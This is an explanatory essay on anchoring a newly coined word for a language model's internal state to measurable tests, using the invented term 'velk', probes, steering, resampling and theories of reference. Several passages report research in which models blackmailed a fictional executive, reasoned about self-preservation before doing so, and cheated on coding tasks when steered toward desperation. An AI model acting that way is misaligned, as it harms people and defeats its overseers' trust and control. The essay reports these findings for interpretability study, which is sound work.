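# How to tie a newly coined word for a language model's internal state to something measurable

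## What a coined word for an internal state is, and what it must be tied to

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. To produce each piece, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers from its input. An internal state is a pattern in those numbers that recurs across texts and changes what the model writes. Existing English words describe some of these states fairly well. People have coined new words for others, and models sometimes coin words too when a user asks what is going on inside them.

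A coined word names something only if a state is present when the word applies and absent when it doesn't, and if someone can tell the two cases apart without asking whoever invented the word. Calling something a state doesn't imply anything about minds. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) counts any change in how a machine responds as a state, whether or not the change resembles a mental one. An internal state is narrower because it must show up in the numbers the model computes before it responds, as well as in the responses.

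### From tokens to self-reports

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They gave it the embedding of an ordinary word such as "accurate", then adjusted only the new token's embedding.

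The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists of numbers from the lists below it. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. Layers differ in what an observer can read from them. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models answering multiple-choice questions. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the layers that revealed the eventual answer were in the second half of the stack.

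An activation of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which a state may be more or less present. The projection of an activation *h* on a direction *v* of length one is a number, *h·v*. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model processed stories it had written about characters who felt that emotion. When a user claimed to have taken increasing doses of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" direction became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" direction became less active.

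A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect whether a state is present. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a probe to estimate whether the answer the model would give after a sentence of reasoning matches its final answer. The formula is *m = σ(w·h + b)*, where *h* is the activation at the end of the sentence, *w* and *b* are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Information can be present even when a probe fails to find it. When Boppana and colleagues tried to predict which of four answers the model would give, probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but a probe that pooled many tokens succeeded.

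Steering means adding a direction *v* to a model's activations *h*, or removing it, to see what changes. Adding it gives *h + αv*, where *α* is a chosen strength. Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios where it could blackmail a fictional executive, and it did so 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. Steering can show that a direction affects behavior, which probing can't do because a probe can pick up a pattern that has no effect.

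A self-report is what a model says about its own internal state. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, includes a training transcript in which the model repeatedly worked out that an area was 24 and then wrote 48. The model explained this by saying "a demon has possessed me". The researchers traced the 48 to an internal "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Training had apparently rewarded the wrong answer, and the model had memorised it. The self-report was roughly right that something was overriding the calculation, but it didn't help identify the cause.

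### Three kinds of coined word

Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing". The term is a *researcher's label*, which starts from evidence, in this case transcripts of a model swinging between two answers. The researchers then found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active inside the model during these episodes. The same feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. Because the behaviour and the feature don't always occur together, anyone using the label has to say which one it names. A researcher's label also has no link to the model's own vocabulary, so a model that has never encountered the word can't use it to report anything.

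A *trained-in word* is a new token whose embedding researchers adjust until prompts containing it produce a certain kind of response, a method known as neologism learning. Hewitt and colleagues trained words on seven sets of example responses, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence ones, and on average a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the examples. The words change output dependably, but because the examples show only output, researchers can train a word without knowing which internal state it brings about, or whether it is the same state each time. In Hewitt and colleagues' set-up, the model could also read the new word but not write it, so it couldn't use the word to report its own state.

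A model can also produce a *self-coined word*. When asked what the end of a conversation is like, for example, it may reject "sadness" and "peace" and produce its own phrase. At first, such a word exists only as text, with no measurement, no set of examples, and no check that the model uses it the same way on another occasion.

Odd vocabulary in a model's output isn't always of this last kind. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on "invented jargon" that appeared in long training runs. The sample is dense shorthand about moves in what looks like a card game, so the coined words describe the task rather than the model. The model typically went back to more normal prose shortly before answering a person.

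### Why coin a word at all

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the fullest argument for new words. They assume that humans and machines share some concepts, but that each also has concepts the other lacks. They give two examples from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and whatever general idea lay behind it still has no human name. Four chess grandmasters later learned concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero, so people can learn at least some machine concepts.

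Even a concept that humans and models seem to share may differ in the details. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a single unit in one of its networks tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to guard against confirmation bias and to remind readers that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

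They also say that a new word is useful when it has the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would almost never be used again, while "thing" applies to everything, so a listener learns nothing from it. For a model, the complete record of one computation is too specific, and a bare description of its outputs is too general. A good name for an internal state should apply across many prompts and still let someone predict what the model will do.

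The position paper grants that a long description in ordinary English may always be possible in place of a coined word, but answers that people who lacked the word "house" would have to describe a house each time and could never form "houseboat". This is a fair point about convenience, but it doesn't show whether a given coined word names anything. The paper's own experiments don't settle that either. In one of them, the researchers trained a word on the responses that Gemma itself rated highest. When asked for "extremely" good responses in this new sense, Gemma produced text that it scored at 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones, on a scale where it nearly always gives a 4. The word captures some of the model's preferences, but it describes responses, as the chess concepts describe chess, so a further argument is needed to show that a word names a state of the model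 itself.

An undated forum post, *LLMs might have subjective experiences, but no concepts for them*, gives a reason to coin words for a model's internal states. Models learn words from human text, and the human words for experience developed to describe human experience. A model can write at length about physical pain although nothing in its training resembled pulling a hand out of a fire. Whatever states its training did produce have no words in that text, and nothing in training rewards the model for finding any. The post is about consciousness, but its argument applies equally well to internal states, and that version is hard to dismiss. It makes a gap in the vocabulary likely but gives no reason to think that any particular coined word fills it.

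The post's remedy is to give models access to their internal states and train them to express what they find, a proposal its author calls "extremely hand-wavy". One commenter replied that models are bad even at explaining how they reached the answer to a maths problem. Another pointed out that the machinery that turns states into language imposes its own interpretation on them. Also, a model rewarded for naming its states will produce names whether or not they are right, unless the people rewarding it can check the names independently.

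### The case for borrowed words, and the charge against them

The alternative to coining a word is to keep using human ones. Anthropic defends using "desperate" by arguing that the word refers to a specific, measurable pattern of activity with demonstrable effects on behaviour. Because desperate people cut corners, the word also gave the researchers a reason to test for cheating, which a meaningless new word would not have done. Steering with the "desperate" direction did increase cheating on coding tasks that had no honest solution.

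The fit is imperfect, though, because in some runs the cheating rose while the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, which isn't how most people picture desperation. The search also began with 171 English words, so it could only find states that English already has a word for.

There is a separate dispute about how much we can conclude from a borrowed word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have structured internal states. For example, one model trained only to predict legal moves in the game Othello built an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when researchers altered that representation. The overview denies that such findings settle whether a system has knowledge or understanding in the human sense. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) would reserve "belief", "desire" and "intention" for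 carefully specified functional roles.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, becomes strategic when a technical term draws force from its everyday meaning while its users can retreat to a narrow definition if anyone objects. They call this practice "glosslighting" and stress that nobody has to intend it. One of their examples is "introspection". Its technical sense is roughly that a model correctly reports a fact about itself which a stronger model can't recover even from the first model's training data. Readers picture a mind looking inward, and the literature keeps that association while hedging the claims that normally come with it. Anthropic's "desperate" is open to some of the same criticism, since the word affects readers in a way a serial number wouldn't, even though the company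 states that its results don't show that models feel anything. In its defence, the word refers to a measured direction, and the steering results hold whatever that direction is called.

A coined word's best feature is probably that it has no everyday meaning, but everyday associations can still attach to it. "Answer thrashing" is made of two English words, and "thrashing" suggests a creature in trouble. LaCroix and colleagues observe that AI already has many neologisms that move quickly from technical into popular use. Defining a new word as "the feeling of having decided" also brings back the everyday associations of "feeling" and "decided".

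### Fluent use proves very little

A language model that is given a new word and a one-line definition will usually use the word correctly from then on. It can do this from the definition alone, without having the state the word refers to, just as it can write about pain without having a body. Similarly, if the user has already used the word in the conversation, that is enough to explain why it reappears in the output.

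A human reader's sense of whether a description fits is a poor guide to its effect on the model, and it can err in either direction. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of words they had trained into it, then put the first synonym into the prompt in place of each word. The synonyms closed only 25% of the gap on average, against 92% for the words themselves. Most of the synonyms were fluent but had little effect. For a word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack", which the researchers at first took for a failure, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later account of the work. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

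The reasons models give for their actions have a similar weakness. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that wrote about self-preservation before blackmailing someone. They deleted those sentences, let the models rewrite the text from that point, and compared the outcomes. When the idea did not reappear, the decision to blackmail hardly changed.

### Velk

"Velk" is an invented word for the state of having settled on a final answer while still writing the reasoning for it. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the answer may be fixed long before the chain ends. English has similar words, but "certain" suggests a feeling and "rationalising" suggests a motive. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", which suggests an audience.

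There is good evidence that models can settle on an answer before they finish reasoning. Datta and colleagues interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer at once. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. How often the answer changes depends a good deal on the task. Counting even brief flips as changes, the answer stayed the same throughout in 98% of cases where the model had to choose a software tool, but in only 19% of problems with a numerical answer. Boppana and colleagues also found much more early settling on questions that mostly test recall than on graduate-level science questions.

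Velk is a good test case because an outsider can use resampling to check whether an answer is settled, without asking the model or examining its activations. The outsider cuts the reasoning off at some sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how often the continuations end in the same answer. Macar and colleagues used 100 continuations per sentence in their blackmail study, and *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) completes the reasoning from every intermediate point of a trace. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) samples 16 continuations at each break in one very long chain. In the first 26% of the chain, the estimated chance of ending at the correct answer varied between 0.62 and 1.00. In a later, settled tail, it stayed at 1.00. The next token was still often uncertain there, but only between interchangeable wordings.

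Resampling measures velk better than forced answering does, because a settled answer is one that survives further reasoning. A model forced to answer immediately may guess B when it would have reached C by reasoning further.

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a model writes 40 sentences about how many tiles cover a floor. From the end of sentence 5, 12 of 20 continuations give 96 tiles. From the end of sentence 14, and from every later point, at least 19 of 20 do. If the cut-off is 19 in 20, the answer is settled from the end of sentence 14, and the model should be in velk for the remaining 26 sentences.

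Resampling shows where the model will end up, but that outcome needn't correspond to any one thing inside the model. The question may be so easy that every path leads to 96, and nothing in the activations indicates that the model has settled on an answer. The probe results of Datta and colleagues count somewhat against this possibility. A single probe trained on all their tasks together did about as well as probes trained on each task separately, which suggests a common signal. We still need to test whether that signal is velk or something that merely tends to accompany it.

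There are four checks to run:

- **Probe.** A classifier that reads only activations should separate settled from unsettled points, as resampling identifies them, on questions it has never seen.
- **Steering.** Adding the candidate direction while the answer is still open should make the model settle sooner, and removing it later should make the answer easier to change.
- **Behaviour.** Velk needs a behavioural signature, a pattern of conduct to expect if the state is present and not otherwise. A model in velk might, for instance, write past a late hint that would have changed its answer ten sentences earlier.
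- **Report.** A model that has learned the word should apply it at the points that the other checks pick out, and should do so because of the state, not because the text looks nearly finished.

The model uses the word only in the last of these, and its usage can't count for much until the other three have identified something for the word to name.

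## Choosing how the word gets its reference

Suppose the first three checks succeed, so researchers have found a direction in the activations that separates settled points from unsettled ones, and steering along it changes how soon the model settles. Whether "velk" names that direction still depends on how the people who introduced the word meant it to refer. They may have meant it as shorthand for a condition, so that anything meeting the condition is velk, or as a name for whatever was going on inside the model in a few recorded cases. As long as the measurements come out as expected, people would apply the word to the same things either way, so it's easy to coin a word without choosing between the two.

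Intuition won't settle later what a newly coined word refers to. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, told volunteers a story about medieval researchers who described "catoblepas", bull-like animals with scales and poisonous breath. No animal fits the description, but in the story the researchers had really seen wildebeest. Catoblepas don't exist if the description fixes what the word refers to, but they do exist, and are wildebeest, if the original contact fixes it. Volunteers who saw both options split about evenly, while those who saw only one mostly agreed with it, whichever it was. When volunteers saw one statement and then its opposite, half accepted both, and nothing in their explanations suggested they had noticed the contradiction. Devitt and Porter conclude that the word had no established use, so nobody could be competent in it. "Velk"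 has no established use either, so its coiners have to stipulate how it refers.

### By description

The simplest choice is to define "velk" as a condition. A model would be in velk when it is still writing its reasoning and at least 19 of 20 continuations would end in the same answer (the cut-off is made up, as before). Testing for this requires only resampling. This is close to what psychologists call an operational definition, and no discovery about activations could show that velk doesn't exist. But velk would then explain nothing, because "The answer is stable because the model is in velk" would only mean that the answer is stable because it is stable.

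Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, is the best-known attack on the description theory, which holds that a name refers to whatever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. The description theory implies that these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", and Kripke thinks they plainly don't. Similar errors happen in real life. Many people know the mathematician Peano only for axioms that Dedekind found first, yet "Peano" doesn't refer to Dedekind.

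Ignorance causes the same problem. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" couldn't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, but still refers to Feynman when using his name. Kripke also warns against circular definitions. Someone who decides to use "Glunk" for the man they call "Glunk" hasn't picked anyone out. Defining velk as "the state the model calls velk" is circular in the same way, unless something else already fixes what the model's word refers to.

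The objections from error and ignorance apply well to people who pick the word up second-hand. A journalist may know only that velk has something to do with how chatbots answer, or may wrongly believe that it makes chatbots boastful, and still be talking about velk. The objections have much less force against the word's coiners. Kripke grants that a person can simply decide that "Gödel" will mean whoever proved the theorem: "There's really nothing preventing it." He also says that the description theory applies mainly to initial baptisms, when someone first names a thing, which is what the coiners of a new word are doing.

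Kripke's favourite example of naming by description is the planet Neptune. The astronomer Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was causing irregularities in the orbits of other planets, and (if the history is right) named it on that basis. The description fixed what the name referred to but did not become its meaning. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would still have been Neptune, even though it would not have caused those irregularities. The people who coined "velk" could likewise use the word to name *the internal state that keeps the answer fixed in these recorded cases*. Velk could then be present even when an unusually strong hint changes the answer. The name could also turn out to refer to nothing, as "Vulcan" did when Le Verrier later used a nonexistent planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

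### By pointing

More often, people name what is in front of them. In Kripke's causal picture of reference, someone points at a baby or a star and names it, and the name then passes along a chain of speakers. As long as each speaker intends to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, it refers to the original baby or star, whatever they believe about it. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

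Names for kinds can start in the same way. *Naming and Necessity* imagines a baptism in which "gold" comes to name the substance that makes up all, or almost all, of the items in a pile. "Almost all" allows for a few lumps of iron pyrites, or fool's gold. Gold is whatever shares the underlying nature of the other items, which turned out to be the atomic number 79. Yellow colour doesn't determine what counts as gold, even though people first sorted the pile by it.

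Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, reaches a similar view through a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, is XYZ rather than H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Earth speaker and a Twin Earth double might have shared every belief and feeling, yet one speaker's "water" referred to H₂O and the other's to XYZ. Being the same liquid as the sample is a theoretical relation, and finding out whether it holds may take any amount of research.

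To name velk this way, the coiners would need a stored sample. Suppose they record, say, 200 activations at points that resampling shows to be settled, and define velk as the state that almost all of them share. As in the Twin Earth case, two models might write the same reasoning, settle at the same sentences and give the same answers by different internal means. If the sample came from one of them, the other is never in velk, however it behaves. This makes velk awkward as a single word for many models, but useful to anyone who cares which mechanism is at work.

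Putnam allows for bad samples. If a person means to point at water but points at a glass of gin, they don't intend the definition to stand, and some fallback condition takes over. In Kripke's account, a few stray items are excluded from the kind. If the sample divides between two substances, people may say that there are two kinds of gold, or they may give up the word. If everything in the sample belongs to one kind that people already knew, and an error of observation made it look new, Kripke says the supposed new kind doesn't exist. So if the 200 activations share nothing except low uncertainty about the next token, which researchers can already measure and name, there is no velk, even though the sample was uniform.

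What the coiners point at also matters. The philosopher Azzouni observes that a sample can consist of events or symptoms rather than pieces of a substance, in which case the word usually names a kind that contains their causes. Transcripts in which a model ignores a hint are symptoms. Activations are probably closer to the cause, though an activation in a late layer may only be a trace of something the model computed earlier.

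A model can also acquire the word through a chain. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, discusses arguments by Mandelkern and Linzen and by Koch that a language model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. A model trained before anyone coined "velk" can't have inherited that word's reference this way. But a user who types the word with an explanation puts the model at the end of a very short chain. If these arguments are sound, the model can then refer to velk much as a layman refers to Feynman, even if it has never been in the state and couldn't recognise it.

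### One activation, many states

Pointing alone doesn't settle which of the many things in front of the speaker gets the name. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* (Douglas 2018) uses an example from Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, a cat called Nana. Whoever named her saw only part of her, for a few minutes. Something has to make "Nana" the name of the whole cat, rather than of the part in view or of those few minutes of her life.

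Activations make the problem much worse. To a rough approximation, an activation is a sum,

*h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ*,

where each *v* is the direction for some state and each *a* is how strongly that state is present. In the invented floor-tile example, the activation at sentence 20 might combine directions for English prose, arithmetic, the number 96 and a late stage in the text with any direction there may be for having settled. Someone who points at *h* points at all of them.

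A more varied sample rules out some of the things velk could refer to. If the sample includes settled points from legal questions, velk can't refer to arithmetic, because not every item involves it. If the coiners also record unsettled points and declare that velk is absent there, it can't refer to English, because the unsettled points are in English too. Velk could still refer to anything that accompanies settling in every recorded case, and lateness in the text is an obvious candidate.

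No finite sample rules out every rival meaning. Douglas recounts an argument from Kripke's later book on Wittgenstein about a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, their past sums fit "plus" and "quus" equally well, so a sceptic can ask what makes it true that they meant plus. We can define a similar rival, "quelk", that fits every item in the sample. Quelk is present when the answer is settled in any text no longer than the longest one in the sample, and in longer texts whenever the model is writing French.

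Devitt's remedy is to add a description to the pointing, so that the baptiser names Nana *as* an animal. Similarly, "velk" would name the state these activations share that has to do with the answer being settled. Martin Kusch objects that the sceptic can reinterpret the description too, and claim that by "individual" the baptiser meant "quindividual", something spread over two people's lives. Douglas answers that the words of the description already have a history of public use, and that other speakers would reject such readings. This seems good enough in practice, although it tells us which readings people would accept, and the sceptic asked what makes them right. "Velk" has no such history, so only the older words in its definition can rule out odd readings. Coiners therefore do better to define it with "answer" and "continuation", which others already apply in agreed ways, than with "commitment".

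Pointing without a description isn't enough to fix what "velk" refers to. In *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) argue that human vision can pick out an object before classifying it. In the experiments they cite, people kept track of several moving shapes among identical distractors, which they could do only by following the shapes' paths. This kind of attention provides a causal link to an object without relying on concepts. The nearest thing in a model is an address, meaning a layer and a position in the text, which picks out one activation without describing it. But "velk" is supposed to name a kind that recurs, and an address doesn't specify which kind.

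The idea of a shared underlying nature may not fit networks as well as it fits gold. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true division into parts. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding such parts, express activations as combinations of many features, and the experimenter's choices affect how fine or coarse those features are. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the model does. If they are right, the coiners must choose how finely to divide the network's states before anyone can determine whether something is "the same state as these". One setting might yield a single state of having settled, and a finer one might yield separate states for settled numbers and settled names.

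### Vehicle and content

Researchers sometimes use "feature" for a pattern inside a model and sometimes for what the pattern represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the two with terms from philosophy. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal pattern, such as a direction, that affects other patterns and the output. The *content* is what the pattern represents.

In the tile problem, "velk" could refer to three things. The first is a pattern that might have the content *the answer is 96*. That can't be velk, because another question would call for a pattern with different content, such as *the answer is Paris*, while velk should be the same in both cases. The second is a pattern with the content *my answer is settled*. That would be a representation of velk, and it could be wrong, as a fuel gauge can show full when the tank is empty. The third is the way the model holds its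 answer. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire differs from intending it to be, although the proposition is the same. Velk looks most like an attitude of this sort, since the model could hold any answer in that way.

The difference affects the tests, because a probe might read the model's estimate of whether it has settled instead of the settling itself, and steering along that direction might make the model announce a decision it hadn't reached. To tell these apart, we need to know what gives a pattern its content, and philosophers disagree about that. Candidates include the inputs that produce it, the outputs it leads to, its training history and its relations to other patterns. Williams and colleagues report an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a pattern carrying information about truth isn't yet a belief, since the model must also use it to drive suitable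 behaviour. Velk should meet the same standard, so a pattern that rises when the answer settles but affects nothing afterwards would be only a symptom.

### By role

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis developed a method for defining words that a theory introduces, and he soon applied it to mental states. He compares the theorist to a detective who reconstructs a murder by saying what X, Y and Z each did. If only one trio did all those things, the detective's account determines who X is, even though the listeners have never met X.

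The method starts from a theory that uses the new word. Lewis was content to build one from commonplaces, or platitudes, about what causes a state and what it causes in turn. Three will do for velk:

- **P1.** Velk begins when the reasoning has made one answer settled.
- **P2.** While velk is present, a hint is less likely to change the final answer.
- **P3.** While velk is present, the model writes fewer sentences that try out a rival answer.

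Joined together, these make one long statement, *T(velk)*. Replacing the new word with a variable gives *T(x)*, which contains only words we had before. "Settled" needs its own measure, and resampling provides it. The definition is then

*velk = the x such that T(x)*,

and it succeeds if exactly one thing fills the role, or in symbols *∃y ∀x (T(x) ↔ x = y)*.

The figures here are made up. Researchers test a direction *a* and find that the projection onto *a* rises at the settling point in 90% of transcripts, which satisfies P1. A late hint changes the answer in 6% of cases normally and in 41% after they remove *a*, which satisfies P2. Removing *a* also raises the share of sentences that try out rivals from 1 in 30 to 1 in 8, which satisfies P3. If no other candidate does as well, "velk" refers to *a*.

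Suppose a direction *b*, at right angles to *a*, gives nearly the same figures. In 1970 Lewis held that if two things fill a word's role, the word names nothing, though he later allowed that it might refer indeterminately to both. The coiners could add a fourth platitude that only one of the two satisfies. If *a* and *b* always occur together, they could say that velk is the pair. A milder version of the problem is unavoidable, because a direction tilted one degree away from *a* would pass almost any test that *a* passes. "Exactly one" therefore has to mean one narrow bundle of directions.

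It may also happen that nothing fills the role. Suppose the best candidate, *c*, satisfies P1 and P2 but not P3, because the model goes on trying out rival answers to no effect. Lewis provided for this by asking for most of the platitudes instead of all of them. The condition becomes

*(P1 and P2) or (P1 and P3) or (P2 and P3)*.

Velk is then *c*, and P3 was a mistake about it. But a looser condition lets in more candidates. If some direction *d* satisfies P1 and P3, the word again has two candidate referents. If nothing satisfies even two platitudes, "velk" refers to nothing, like "Vulcan", the name given to a supposed planet that turned out not to exist.

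Lewis's answer to the twin models differs from Putnam's. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), he imagines a Martian in whom the inflation of small cavities in the feet plays the role of pain, and he counts the Martian as in pain. He also imagines a madman whose pain has bizarre causes and effects. Lewis counts him as in pain too, because he is in the state that plays that role in most people. By the same reasoning, a model that settles through an unfamiliar mechanism is in velk, and a model can be in velk even when the state occasionally fails to play its usual role.

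This is still a description theory, so the problem in Kripke's Gödel–Schmidt example can arise here too. If the platitudes are mostly false of the state the researchers have been studying but true of one they never recorded, "velk" refers to the unrecorded one. Whether that is a defect depends on what they wanted the word for.

### By recognition

Some concepts seem to need neither a theory nor a stored sample. In *Phenomenal States* (1990), Brian Loar describes someone who notices an unfamiliar succulent in the California desert and soon becomes good at spotting others. This person can think "there's another of those" without a name or definition for the plant, and the thought refers to the kind of plant that triggers the recognition. Loar used such recognitional concepts to explain how people think about their own experiences.

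This option requires a model that can write "velk" as well as read it, which rules out the set-up of Hewitt and colleagues. People would show the model examples labelled by resampling and correct it until it wrote "velk" at settled points and nowhere else. The word would then refer to whatever reliably causes the model to write it.

If the rule is that a word names whatever triggers it, the word may not name an internal state of the right sort. For example, if phrases such as "so the total is" trigger the word, it names the appearance of a nearly finished argument. The rule also needs a restriction, because if the word names everything that ever triggers it, the model can never use it incorrectly. The usual restriction is to what triggers the word under normal conditions, or under the conditions in which the model learned it, and someone other than the model has to specify those conditions.

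Recognition and measurement can pick out the same thing, as they do with heat. According to *Naming and Necessity*, people picked out heat as whatever produces a certain sensation in them, and it turned out to be the motion of molecules. Heat would exist even if nobody could feel it. Someone who detected it only with an instrument might have a different concept of it, but that concept would still refer to the same thing. So a researcher using a probe and a model trained to use the word "velk" could have different concepts with the same referent, provided that the same state causes both the probe's reading and the model's use of the word.

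### The diary of "S"

In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" on each day that he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in other words, and the sensation has no outward sign. He can only concentrate on the sensation as he writes, and so point to it inwardly. This is supposed to ensure that he will remember the connection between "S" and the sensation correctly in future. But he has no criterion for whether he has remembered it correctly. Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here, because whatever seems right to him will be right.

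A. J. Ayer disagreed in *Can There Be a Private Language?* (1954). He imagines a Robinson Crusoe, alone since infancy, who invents words for the birds on his island and then for his own sensations. Ayer sees no reason why Crusoe could name the birds but not the sensations. He argues that every check ends in an act of recognition. A traveller who doubts his memory of a train time can look it up in a timetable, but he still has to recognise the printed figures. If every act of recognition needed a further test, the testing would never end. Ayer concludes that the diarist may trust his memory just as the traveller trusts his eyes.

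Rush Rhees replied to Ayer in the same symposium that Crusoe may make the same mark on the same occasions, but that this regularity doesn't amount to using a word. Applying a word wrongly is different from starting to use it in a new way, and nothing in Crusoe's solitary practice distinguishes the two.

Wittgenstein's own answer was simpler. A timetable exists apart from the traveller's memory and can show that it is wrong, but the diarist can only compare his present impression with his memory of the first "S", and nothing independent supports that memory. He is like someone who buys a second copy of the morning paper to check that the first was accurate. Ayer is right that checks come to an end somewhere, but that doesn't make a judgement a check on itself.

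A model that coins a word for its own state, with nothing measured, is in the diarist's position. The solution can be simple. In Wu and Xiao (2026), *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, pairs of small agents learned to communicate from scratch, without human language. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's to do the task. The tokens they exchanged came to carry mainly the sender's state. The agents also learned to detect when the token echoed back to them differed from the one they had meant to send. Wu and Xiao leave open whether the agents feel anything. The experimenters could read both the tokens and the states and compare them, so the link between the two doesn't rest on an agent's impression.

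A language model's activations are just as open to inspection. Researchers can store an activation and rerun the text to produce it again, whereas the diarist can never get Tuesday's sensation back. A probe's readings can therefore conflict with the model's use of "velk", a check the diary lacked. The check is independent only if the probe is trained on something other than the model's use of the word, such as resampling results. Using a probe trained on the points where the model wrote "velk" would be like checking a newspaper against a second copy of it.

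Even a good probe is trained on finitely many examples, so "quelk" fits its training data as well as "velk" does. The probe also can't determine whether we should defer to it or to the model when they disagree. People have to decide that, and Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a more capable model wouldn't change this. On this view, which draws on Wittgenstein, only the human side of a conversation enforces standards of correctness. A model could report its states with perfect reliability and still not be following a rule, because following a rule means having a place in a practice where others can hold you to account. Fenoglio acknowledges that no behavioural evidence could show that a model has such a place, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. We credit other people with reference because of how they use words, draw distinctions and accept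 corrections, and Rhee, more generous than Fenoglio, thinks models may have a derivative form of it. This dispute matters for what the model is doing when it writes "velk", but it doesn't affect whether the word refers when a researcher uses it, just as "temperature" refers even though thermometers don't understand the word.

A probe gives "velk" a public use as a report of a measured state, and what the state feels like, if it feels like anything, plays no part in that use. Wittgenstein imagines a similar case in section 270, where an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen whenever he writes "S" for a sensation. He can then use "S" to report his blood pressure without the instrument, and it no longer matters whether he has recognised the sensation correctly. *Naming and Necessity* treats the question whether sensation words need outward signs as separate from its account of reference,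 so naming velk by pointing doesn't commit anyone to an answer.

### When a measurement surprises us

The options lead to different conclusions about what the word refers to when something unexpected turns up. In the table, "description" means the condition about continuations alone, and "sample" means the baptism of recorded activations.

| Surprise | Description | Sample | Role | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
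| Answers settle, but no common internal state lies behind it | Velk exists, as a fact about outputs | The baptism fails and there is no velk | Nothing fills the role, so there is no velk | Velk is whatever else triggers the word |
| Another model settles by a different mechanism | It is in velk | It is not in velk | It is in velk | It is in velk only if the same state triggers the word there |
| The usual state is present, but the answer later changes | Not velk | Velk | Velk, if the state normally fills the role | Velk, if the state normally triggers the word |
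| The state turns out to be one that researchers had already named | Velk exists and tends to accompany that state | There is no new kind | Velk exists and is that state | Velk is that state under another name |
| The model writes "velk" whenever a text looks nearly finished | The model misuses the word | The model misuses the word | The model misuses the word | The word names that look |

Combining the options leaves the conflicts in place. Devitt and Porter think biologists tie "echidna" to an animal's deep nature and "predator" to what an animal does, and that everyday words such as "water" probably depend on both. When something meets only one of the two conditions for a mixed word, there is no fact about whether the word applies. English speakers can tolerate this for "water" because such cases are rare, but they may be common for a state that nobody has yet found.

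For velk, the Neptune method is probably the best choice, using Lewis's platitudes to choose which effects matter. The coiners could write: *velk is the internal state, if there is one, that keeps the answer fixed at these recorded points and makes late hints less effective*. "Internal state" excludes the mere fact that continuations agree, and "if there is one" allows for the word to refer to nothing. They should also write down beforehand what they will say if two states fit the definition, and whether a different mechanism in another model counts. The definition shouldn't mention the model's own habit of using the word, because then the model could not be wrong in using it.

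## What psychology learned from naming inner states

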